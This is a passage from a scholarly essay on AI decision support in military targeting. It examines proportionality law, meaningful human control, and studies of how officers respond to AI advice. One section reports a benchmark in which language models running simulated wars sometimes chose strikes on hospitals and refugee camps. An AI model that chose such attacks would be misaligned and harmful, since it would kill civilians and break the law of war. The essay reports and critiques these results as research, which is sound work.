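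*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a more modest and therefore more plausible model. It estimates the civilian harm from attacks on an enemy's AI systems but does not judge whether that harm is excessive. The model is an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and relations that a program can reason over. Its inputs include the type of AI system, the method of attack, the links to civilian systems, and the duration, spread, severity and likelihood of the harm. Under one rule, the program recommends measures to reduce the harm if it is severe and has a probability of at least 0.75. The paper demonstrates the model on an invented cyberattack against an enemy decision-support system that shares its data infrastructure with civilian hospitals.

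Maathuis and Cools had no correct answers to test this model against. They wrote its rules and showed that the rules could represent one case, which does not establish how accurate the estimates would be. But an analyst can trace which values triggered a warning, and the warning prompts planners to reduce the harm instead of giving them permission to accept it. Somebody still has to choose the threshold. Under this rule, severe harm with a probability of 0.74 triggers no warning, although the law requires feasible precautions against that harm too.

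### Hidden and stated exchange rates

Programmers may be able to fit proportionality into a table partly because of how lawyers have come to think of it. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that proportionality has changed from a space for discretion within particular rules into a much broader search for compromise. In their view, proportionality and AI decision support suit each other because both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to turn the world into data. They trace this way of thinking from US law to US warfare and its decision-support systems, and from there to the law of war. If they are right, keeping a person in charge achieves less than one might hope, because an officer who has learned to think in costs and benefits may make much the same calculation as the software.

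Dorsey, the critic of casualty thresholds, trusts the officer's judgement more. Her article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025) is about what she calls "quantification logics", the translation of complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical or statistical models. She traces the habit back to the Vietnam War, when US forces used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure pacification through indicators such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective inputs and manipulated data undermined the system, and it missed much of what was happening on the ground. This is an example of the McNamara fallacy, the assumption that what cannot be measured does not matter. In Dorsey's account, AI decision support speeds up and extends a habit that already existed.

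Her main legal worry is that seeing a number on a screen may lead staff to weigh nine deaths before anyone has asked how to avoid them. Like Zhou and Greipl, she accepts AI tools as an aid to human judgement but not as a replacement for it. She wants officers to train by comparing past cases instead of applying numerical limits.

The Vietnam example shows that officials can trust a bad measure for a long time, but not that they would have decided better with no measure. Dorsey's argument rests on history, law and research on human reasoning in other fields, such as medicine, so it does not settle how officers respond to a number.

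A good reply to both articles is that people already use an exchange rate without stating it. Suppose the officer would approve the strike on the communications room at three expected deaths and refuse it at nine. If the room's score of 6 is fair, her rate is at least 0.5 deaths per point and below 1.5. Suppose that a week later she approves a strike with eight expected deaths on a target with a score of 5, which implies a rate of at least 1.6. Either the strikes differ in some way that the scores left out, or she has been inconsistent and has given the people in the second building less protection. Nobody would notice this if her rate were hidden. A stated rate would let lawyers, legislators and the public argue about it before the war, and would give two families in similar buildings the same protection regardless of which officer was on duty.

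*'Excessive' ambiguity*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, examines US practice and argues that states need further institutional mechanisms and methods to clarify proportionality assessments, though it does not propose a formula.

The reply is right that officers make trade-offs even if they refuse to write them down, but it doesn't show that they would choose better by starting from a rate. An observer can describe any consistent set of choices as if it followed a rate, even if the officer never used one. She may have refused the strike with nine deaths because the intelligence about dawn was weak, or because another flight could watch the building for an hour first. Using a rate of one death per point, she would also have refused that strike, but for a different reason, and she would have approved a six-death strike with the same weak intelligence.

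Publishing the rate creates another difficulty, because an armed group that knew it could move enough families into the building to put the room off limits. Keeping the rate secret would remove that incentive, but it would also prevent public debate, which was one of the main reasons for stating the rate. The rate could also harden into law. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a book chapter on AI and targeting, argues that the use of AI leads to a "mechanisation" and "objectivisation" of the law. This could happen if officers began to treat the rate as the meaning of "excessive" rather than as a policy. If the rate were wrong, applying it consistently would then repeat the same error in every strike.

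A more promising use of the reply would be to look for inconsistencies without fixing a rate. Software could retrieve ten earlier strikes on communications rooms and point out that the officer refused one with fewer expected deaths. This resembles the comparison with past cases that Dorsey favours, and software is good at finding similar cases. People would still have to say which of the ten strikes were excessive, and the officer would have to explain why tonight's strike is different.

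### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, appear to avoid the exchange rate. They can take a written description and give a reasoned answer in words, so nobody has to score the communications room out of ten. But training has given them tendencies of some kind, which researchers can discover only by testing.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional countries in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

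Drinkall's analysis focused on ten of the possible strikes. Five were on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were on dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes, such as a bridge or a power facility. He gave each strike a casualty value by averaging civilian deaths in three historical events. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, on a railway station as 30 and on a residential city as 221. He then calculated the number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, the number on dual-use targets, the average casualty value of the strikes, and the highest casualty value in each simulation, averaged across simulations.

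| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two thirds | about one third | about one sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked purely civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 did so significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The average casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. The models' choices became more harmful as the conflict went on, with the average across all models rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to most results.

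These results count against putting such a model in a headquarters without further work. Six countries with three actions each per turn can take up to 252 actions over 14 turns, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes amount to roughly one action in 73. That is rare, but an officer who ordered attacks on hospitals or refugee camps that often would soon be removed from her post.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence about proportionality. Choosing a hospital as a target breaks the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, so the question of excessive harm does not arise. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value in the benchmark, so an airbase next to a crowded suburb counts the same as one in the desert. The dual-use strikes are closer to the apartment case, but none of the four measures represents the military advantage of a strike, and harm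 can be excessive only in relation to that advantage. The measures also overlap. Every civilian target has a higher casualty value than any dual-use one, so a model that attacks more civilian targets will tend to have a higher average casualty value.

Drinkall also acknowledges that half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and that there was no human comparison group. He presents the casualty values as relative indicators, not predictions. The three companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the ranking is out of date and a buyer would have to repeat the test.

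Drinkall describes a different kind of test, a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models illegal targeting orders and treated refusals as a sign of respect for the law. He argues that refusals are useful but not enough, because real conflicts also involve many choices that are not plainly illegal. A model could refuse an order to bomb a hospital but still, when left to plan a campaign, choose a long series of strikes on power stations with little regard for the people who depend on them.

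A test of the third task would need files like the officer's, with a lawful target, an expected advantage and a number of expected deaths. Researchers could check several things without knowing the correct verdict. If the expected deaths rise from three to nine and nothing else changes, the model should not become more likely to approve the strike. If only the nationality of the residents changes, the verdict should stay the same. If the file mentions a smaller bomb, the model should point out that option before weighing the deaths against the advantage. A model that fails these checks is unfit to advise on a strike. Passing them would not show that the model's threshold for excessive harm is correct, and comparing its verdicts with those of a panel of experts would settle this only if the experts agreed with one another.

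### Ability and authority

Critics of automated proportionality judgements often conflate the claim that machines are bad at judging whether harm is excessive with the claim that the law gives that judgement to a person. The first claim depends on the technology and may soon be out of date.

Woodcock, who helped to write the weighting model of 2022, later examined how decision-support systems affect legal reasoning. According to the Asser Institute (2023), a research centre in The Hague, she concluded that these systems "currently lack the capacity" for the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. The word "currently" leaves room for better systems. Dorsey goes further and expects that algorithmic systems will always lack the flexibility to deal with the qualitative side of military decisions. Advances in engineering could prove that prediction wrong. A future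 model might apply the same standard every night, notice every time that a smaller bomb was an option, and explain its verdict better than a tired officer. It would be the better judge on those points, and an argument that relied on machines being bad at this would lose most of its force.

The second claim would hold even if the software improved, because Article 57 and the Galić test both apply to people. A state can discipline or prosecute an officer who approves an unlawful strike, but it can't do that to a program. States could agree on different rules, but that would be a political decision.

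The legal claim is limited because the treaty does not forbid advice, and commanders already consult military lawyers before difficult strikes. If a tool had a long record of detecting harm that staffs overlook, a reasonable commander might even be wrong to ignore its warnings. The law therefore permits the officer to look at a machine's verdict, but it matters how she uses it.

Suppose her screen reads "proportionate". If the tool works like the one with the exchange rate, this means that somebody once chose to accept one death per point and that the tool has calculated three deaths and a score of six. If she asks the staff, she may learn the rate, who chose it and that the count of residents dates from before the war. She may also conclude that she would have accepted no more than two deaths for this room, given how weak the intelligence about dawn is. The screen would then accurately show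 someone else's judgement, and she would have a duty to refuse the strike.

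## When does human approval count as control?

An officer makes a judgement when she finds out where a tool's verdict comes from and refuses the strike because she would accept fewer deaths than the verdict allows. If a colleague just reads the same verdict and signs, the approval is only formal. Campaigners, philosophers and lawyers have tried for more than a decade to say what such approval lacks, usually calling it meaningful human control.

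### From killer robots to casualty forecasts

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a tension in British policy. The government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The note considered this legal if the controlling system properly assessed proportionality and the other legal principles. A minister could have described even that as human control, since somebody would still have set the aircraft's mission, but adding the word "meaningful" ruled out this reading.

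The group set three minimum requirements. First, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A footnote describes the weighing of proportionality as a moral judgement. The law develops as people argue over such judgements and choose to comply, and the group argued that handing the judgements to machines would change the nature of the law.

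In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) says that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Bad decision support could reduce a person to that role just as a bad weapon could, and lawyers have since applied the concept of control to both. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the assumption that such tools merely assist. They argue that software that helps to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement, although a person still takes the decision.

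The phrase "meaningful human control" became vaguer as it spread. Article 36 had called for control "over individual attacks", but UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping those words, which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. Proportionality requires control over each attack, because the law requires a separate weighing every time.

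Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects that the information requirement adds nothing, since the law of war already obliges commanders to gather such information. The objection is largely right about proportionality. This overlap also makes the requirement easier to defend, because an army that dislikes the phrase "meaningful human control" is still bound by the underlying legal duties.

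### Would the decision change if the facts did?

In the best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" without controlling much. The person may be able to influence only an unimportant part of the process, or may lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond well.

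Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. For example, the system would have to register whether children were at the target. A good record is not enough to meet this condition. They cite an image classifier that successfully distinguished wolves from huskies, but did so by relying on the snow in the background. An occupancy model that counts phones may have the same flaw, since it works only while the number of phones reflects the number of people.

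The same test applies to the person who approves. Suppose the intelligence about the dawn assault is discredited at 1.30, or the forecast rises from three deaths to thirty. If the officer would then refuse, her approval depended on the facts. We can learn nothing about the strike from her colleague's signature if he would have signed anyway.

Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. In the apartment case, an engineer might know that the tool uses a pre-war count of residents while the officer assumes the count is current.

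Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it on this account, which is why she is to blame. The tracing condition is also too easy to meet for proportionality, because a designer could satisfy it. Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty on those who plan or decide upon the attack, and an engineer who built the tool two years earlier has made no proportionality judgement about this building.

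Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons for two options sometimes make neither one better, without making them equally good. The officer might have to choose between a large bomb that is almost certain to destroy the communications room and is expected to kill nine people, and a small one that has a 60 per cent chance of destroying it and is expected to kill two. Careful officers could disagree, and even a system that tracked every relevant reason perfectly would have no single right answer to recommend.

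This affects what counts as an explanation. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. That is a genuine reason, but it doesn't explain why the banana's creaminess outweighs the pear's sweetness. A targeting tool would leave the same gap if it recommended the large bomb because that bomb would reliably destroy the room. The officer needs to know why the extra reliability was worth seven more lives, and if the tool has a built-in answer, she needs to see it. Kozlovski suggests, among other things, that software should detect such cases and hand them to a person.

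### Reasoning that a recommendation can displace

Woodcock argues that proportionality, although usually called a rule, works like a standard. Lawyers use "standard" for a law that calls for judgement in the circumstances, unlike a rule in the narrow sense, such as a speed limit. On this view, the law protects civilians partly by requiring a certain quality of reasoning from commanders and their teams. A study showing that machines caused fewer deaths would therefore leave part of the legal question open.

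A tool that recommends a strike can displace that reasoning, because it assesses the building by its resemblance to past data and gives the officer a conclusion before she has considered the residents. She may then look only for information that confirms it. Tools that only supply information can have a similar effect, since a person or program has already decided what is relevant. Woodcock gives the example of software that counts the civilians in an area and has learned to classify certain men as fighters. Of the 36 people in the apartment building, it might classify 12 as fighters because of their age and phone contacts. If one in four people present were expected to die, the forecast of civilian deaths would fall from nine to six, and the officer would not know that anyone had been left out.

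The list of options can also influence her choice. If a database records the relay mast on the hillside as ordinary telephone equipment, the screen may offer three ways of bombing the apartment building and no way of hitting the mast, leaving her to choose freely among the wrong options.

Woodcock's case against recommendations is less decisive than her point about information, because commanders also judge new cases by comparing them with old ones, and human staffs also leave options off their lists. But an officer can ask an analyst why the mast is missing. Woodcock asks for a basic understanding of how the software works, an explanation of the particular output and a justification of how people used it, but not a complete technical account.

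### Is one officer the right place to look?

The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate concentrates too much on individual operators and weapons. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), she compared several rival formulas and found that they require much the same of people. In her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. After examining how militaries operate, she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

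She proposes instead looking at control across the whole targeting process. The specialist who picks the fuse or the analyst who chooses a figure for the residents may affect the number of deaths more than the officer does. An article at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by one of the people who developed the concept, similarly describes human control as the structures people create to manage war. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes understanding control through command, and asks whether anyone can control actions that outpace human thought.

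Ekelhof is right about how armies work, and a better count of residents may save more people than more careful thought by the person who approves the strike. Still, everyone in a process can be competent while nobody is left to answer the essential question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related point against the claim that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough. They argue that a procedure can require a commander to assess a complicated system without making her able to do it. And if one analyst knows about the families and another knows about the assault, someone still has to weigh them against each other.

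Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies legitimise faulty tools as a result, because having an overseer creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors escape accountability.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the tool. Secrecy would complicate this process for an army. Green's survey also covers government in general, so it does not show that trained officers must fail at oversight. But it does shift the burden of proof to the army, which has to show that the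 humans who approve each strike can catch a bad estimate, because their approval alone does not establish this.

### Six working conditions

Existing lists of what control requires mostly concern weapons. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) drew on official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and identified five core elements, including awareness and weaponeering (choosing a weapon and how to use it). A list by Boutin and Woodcock, which *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) applies to army command, includes understanding how a system operates and being able to monitor its reliability and judge whether a use of force is legal. These lists, the duties in Article 57 and the arguments above suggest six conditions for a proportionality judgement that relies on an estimate.

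In this version of the apartment strike, the screen shows three expected deaths from the large bomb, based on the pre-war count. The officer meets all six conditions. Her colleague, on duty in another headquarters with the same file, only signs the approval.

1. *The approver knows what the number counts and omits.* The officer knows that the figure covers residents whom the bomb kills outright. She adds the wounded, the wrecked flats and the clinic that may lose power. Her colleague takes "three" to be the whole of the civilian harm.
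2. *The approver sees the estimate's uncertainty and source.* Her file gives the date of the resident count, so she calls the analyst, hears about the displaced families and learns that the figure could be nine. His file gives a single digit and no date.
3. *The approver can ask for alternatives.* She asks about the mast, a smaller bomb and a strike at ten in the morning. The staff can answer before dawn, which matters, because an answer at noon would be useless. His screen has two buttons, one to approve and one to reject.
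4. *The approver has time.* The call and a new estimate for the smaller bomb take 25 minutes. She received the file at 1.10 and decides at 1.40. He received it at 1.35 along with four others, so he has one minute for each.
5. *The approver can refuse without penalty.* Her superiors may dislike a refusal, but it will not harm her career. He has noticed that his general asks about every refusal and never about an approval.
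6. *The approver can state reasons beyond the output.* She approves the smaller bomb. She records that two sources confirm the assault, that the mast carries none of the relevant signals and that waiting would be too late. She also explains why she accepts a greater risk that the room survives. He can record only that the tool forecast three deaths.

Her colleague may be just as conscientious, but most of the conditions depend on the people who designed the file, staffed the headquarters and decided how to treat refusals. He could protest, or refuse to sign anything he has not had time to read, and the law would support him. But if an army relies on officers to do this every night, it has not given them control.

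Urgency complicates the fourth condition. A pilot who sees a crowd in the courtyard may have ten seconds to decide. Stopping the attack can still be a real judgement, because the pilot can see the reason and the decision spares people. Approving an attack that quickly is harder to defend unless someone has done the weighing beforehand and the pilot only has to confirm that nothing has changed.

### Relying on an estimate one cannot check

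An officer who meets the conditions can ask when the residents were counted, but even she cannot recalculate the blast or inspect a neural network. Kozlovski discusses a case by Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, who hires staff for a company, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasons and justifiably trusts the accreditation. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly to blame for the discrimination. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot properly explain the rejection and can only report what the system recommended.

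The officer already relies on things she cannot check. Using a weapon table, for example, is usually reasonable because engineers have tested the warheads, the method allows for error, and the physics of fragments is the same in wartime as in peacetime. Trust in a human analyst has a different basis. Nobody can observe his reasoning directly, but the officer can ask how he reached his figure, she may know how accurate he was last month, and he can volunteer that the old count worries him. He might bluff, so questioning him helps but proves little by itself.

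A machine-learning estimate of the number of residents deserves similar trust only if someone has tested the model in similar conditions. Suppose developers tested it on 200 buildings before the war, and its estimates were within a tenth of the true number for 180 of them. That 90 per cent success rate would be a good reason to use the model in peacetime, but it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy once families have moved in with relatives and begun to share phones.

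The officer can reasonably trust the estimate of the warhead's effects and still question the number of residents. If the estimate ranges from three deaths to nine, she can ask whether she would approve the strike at both numbers. If so, she can approve it without resolving her doubt about the residents, provided the range is credible. If she would approve at three but refuse at nine, she has to find out more, change the plan or refuse.

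Much of the checking can happen earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision avoidance system in split-second emergencies. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, but has a duty to check the system in advance or have others check it. Designers have a duty to make this possible. The officer should likewise ask before her shift whether anyone has compared the tool's forecasts with recent outcomes in this city. During the night, she can then concentrate on what is unusual about the building. If nobody has made the comparison, official accreditation gives her much weaker grounds for trust than Herbert had.

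### Who answers if the estimate was wrong?

Suppose the colleague's strike goes ahead with the large bomb and kills nine residents instead of three. Even if the strike was unlawful, that would not by itself make him a criminal. The Rome Statute of 1998, which established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated".

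The Protocol's rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall". "Clearly" excludes close cases, so if reasonable commanders could disagree about whether nine deaths were excessive, a prosecution should fail. "Overall" suggests that judges may consider the attack's contribution to a wider operation. The knowledge requirement is also stricter than the Protocol's test of what the attacker could expect. An officer who had heard about the displaced families but never asked how many there were might break the Protocol's rule without knowing that the strike would cause clearly excessive harm.

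The Elements of Crimes, which helps the court's judges apply the Rome Statute, says in a footnote that the attacker must have made the value judgement about excessiveness. Lawyers dispute how far this protects someone who never thought about it. A literal reading favours the colleague, who can truthfully say that he weighed nothing, over an officer whose questions gave her the knowledge a prosecutor must prove. Military discipline can partly correct this, because an army can punish negligence that the Statute does not cover.

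The apartment strike may fall outside this provision, which covers wars between states. The Statute has no equivalent crime for conflicts with armed groups, although some national laws, including Germany's, have one.

Superiors can be liable in two ways. Under command responsibility, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may be none if the colleague lacked the necessary knowledge. The Statute also covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent. A general who knew that the tool hid two thirds of the deaths, and used it to get clearly excessive strikes approved, could be guilty even if every officer who signed acted in good faith.

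The state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. An honest and unavoidable mistake about the residents would still not be a violation. The case is harder if an intelligence office had reports of the displaced families but never passed them to the team that maintained the tool. Each person may have acted reasonably on what they knew, and it is unsettled whether the law should combine their knowledge. The state would at least struggle to call the mistake unavoidable, since it chose the tool, held the reports and could have given them to the team.

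## How do people judge, alone and with a machine's advice?

An officer may judge badly even with a current count of residents, half an hour to read the file and the freedom to refuse. Experiments can show how people approve strikes or identify targets, and whether a machine's advice changes their behaviour. Critics of AI decision support mostly fear automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting that advice too readily.

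Both terms compare trust with accuracy. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation isn't biased if nearly all of them are right and she can't spot the others, while an officer who rejects half of them may be making a serious mistake. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of aversion. In its account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

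### How far do people agree without a machine?

The reasonable commander standard reliably protects civilians only if competent officers judge similar cases in similar ways. Suppose an army asks 100 officers how many expected civilian deaths they would accept to destroy the communications room. If every answer lies between four and six, all of them would approve the strike at three deaths and refuse it at nine. If the answers range evenly from one to twenty, 90 officers would approve at three deaths and 60 would still approve at nine, so what happened to the families would depend heavily on which officer was on duty.

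In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman and colleagues tested how far military and academic experts agree about proportionality, and found enough disagreement to call the protection it gives civilians unreliable. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2016) had already found that both the facts of a case and the political preferences of the person judging it affect proportionality judgements. It is reassuring that the facts matter, but the influence of politics is harder to accept if it means that one officer's convictions give civilians less protection than another's.

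Personal attitudes also seem to matter among people closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on decisions about strikes. A reader who summarised some of the study's tables in a comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reported that men approved more strikes than women, and that approval also rose with conservative views and with vengefulness towards the adversary. A blog comment is weak evidence for a statistical finding, but the study's abstract also says that trust in the machine varied with "individual predispositions".

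Of these attitudes, vengefulness should worry a lawyer more than political views. Two officers with different politics may honestly disagree about how much the communications room matters to the war, and the law allows some disagreement of this kind. But a wish to punish the enemy is neither civilian harm nor a concrete and direct military advantage, so it does not belong on either side of the comparison.

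If people disagree this much, researchers can't mark an approval as wrong just because other officers would have refused. They can compare how people respond to different versions of the same strike, or use a simpler task that has a right answer. The experiments on AI advice include both designs.

### Does it matter who proposed the strike?

For *Black Box Warfare*, researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with the replica. They compared people's decisions when the information came from a machine with their decisions when it came from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people. The difference was largest when the strike involved high collateral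 damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

This result counts against the assumption, common in the legal literature, that officers will defer to a machine. Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also cautions that his own evidence comes from a single study with clear limitations. His account gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it doesn't show whether using a machine meant two fewer approvals in every hundred or thirty fewer.

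The finding applies more directly to intelligence about targets than to forecasts of civilian deaths. In the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which appears to describe the plan for the same study, participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. Neither the plan nor Shereshevsky's account suggests that the researchers separately varied whether AI or humans estimated the casualties. An officer might doubt a machine's claim that a radio is on the third floor and still accept its forecast of nine deaths, or the reverse.

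A lower approval rate for the machine also does not show whether participants trusted it too little. Suppose 100 officers read a strike file from a machine and another 100 read the same file from human analysts. Sixty approve the machine's version and 75 approve the analysts'. The gap is 15 approvals whether or not the strike was justified. If the intelligence was sound and the expected harm clearly acceptable, 40 officers were wrong to reject the machine's proposal. If the intelligence was so weak that everyone should have refused, 60 officers were wrong to approve it.

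The evidence against automation bias therefore suggests only that officers did not defer to the machine more than to people. They may still have deferred to both too readily. If the officer's colleague signs recommendations without reading them, the families in the apartment strike are no safer when those recommendations come from people.

The source may matter more to officers when more civilians might die because they demand stronger evidence for a more harmful strike and regard a machine's evidence as weaker. That would be sensible if nobody had tested the machine in similar conditions. They may also want a human colleague to share responsibility for the deaths, or object to a machine proposing to kill so many people. Approval rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these motives. If an officer knows that the machine and the analysts are equally reliable, but would accept the same expected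 deaths on the advice of only one of them, the officer is applying the proportionality rule inconsistently.

Aversion looks protective here because the machine was proposing strikes, so distrust led to fewer approvals. But a tool can also warn against a strike. If it detected 36 people in a building where the analysts had counted 12, an officer who distrusted machines might dismiss the warning and approve the attack, putting the families in greater danger.

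### Tasks with a right answer

To measure whether people trust a machine too much (automation bias), researchers need to know when the machine is wrong, so Kahn and colleagues asked people to identify aircraft, a task with known answers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The civilians came from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults. In that larger group, automation bias followed a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects it.

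Participants learned to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The researchers hid parts of the images to make the task harder. In most rounds, participants then saw the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

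The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
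| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The error rates roughly double in the fourth row because about half of the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The fourth row therefore better shows how easily a bad recommendation misleads people. Its figures are also adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and background knowledge of AI. On either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as civilians.

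These error rates are easier to interpret than the figures for how often people changed their answers at all. Kahn and colleagues report two measures of switching without reconciling them. The rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in the summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the comparison of the different kinds of advice. Cadets switched less often than civilians on both measures.

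By the lower measure, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described testing as still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. Civilians switched almost as often under either description of testing, in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of trials respectively.

One sentence about testing made cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answers. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is reasonable, but in this experiment the advice from advisers described as tested was designed to be right no more often than the other advice. An officer could react the same way to a certificate on a targeting tool, even if the developers ran all their tests before the war.

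The comparison of algorithm aversion between cadets and civilians is much less secure. Kahn and colleagues say that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, and that this was more common than accepting wrong advice. They describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their table appears to include agreements as well. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine experimental conditions offered AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The advice was right at random half the time, so it should have contradicted the first answer in about 262 of them, but the table has 516.

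If the table includes agreements, a cadet who correctly said "enemy", heard the AI say "enemy" and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This would inflate the aversion rate, probably more for the cadets, who were more often right in practice. We could then conclude little from the findings that both groups were equally averse and that aversion was more common than bias. The gap in automation bias would remain and might grow, because a participant who has already given the wrong answer can't be misled into it, and civilians probably started out wrong more often.

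It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so following wrong advice is less of a failing. However, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the cadets still did better after the adjustment.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but acknowledge that their design can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. They were also more cautious about it, and tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree. But background knowledge of AI did not significantly predict errors. The cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality and sex, and they took the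 survey in 2025, after chatbots had become common. All the cadets volunteered from a course with 529 students, for a tiny amount of course credit.

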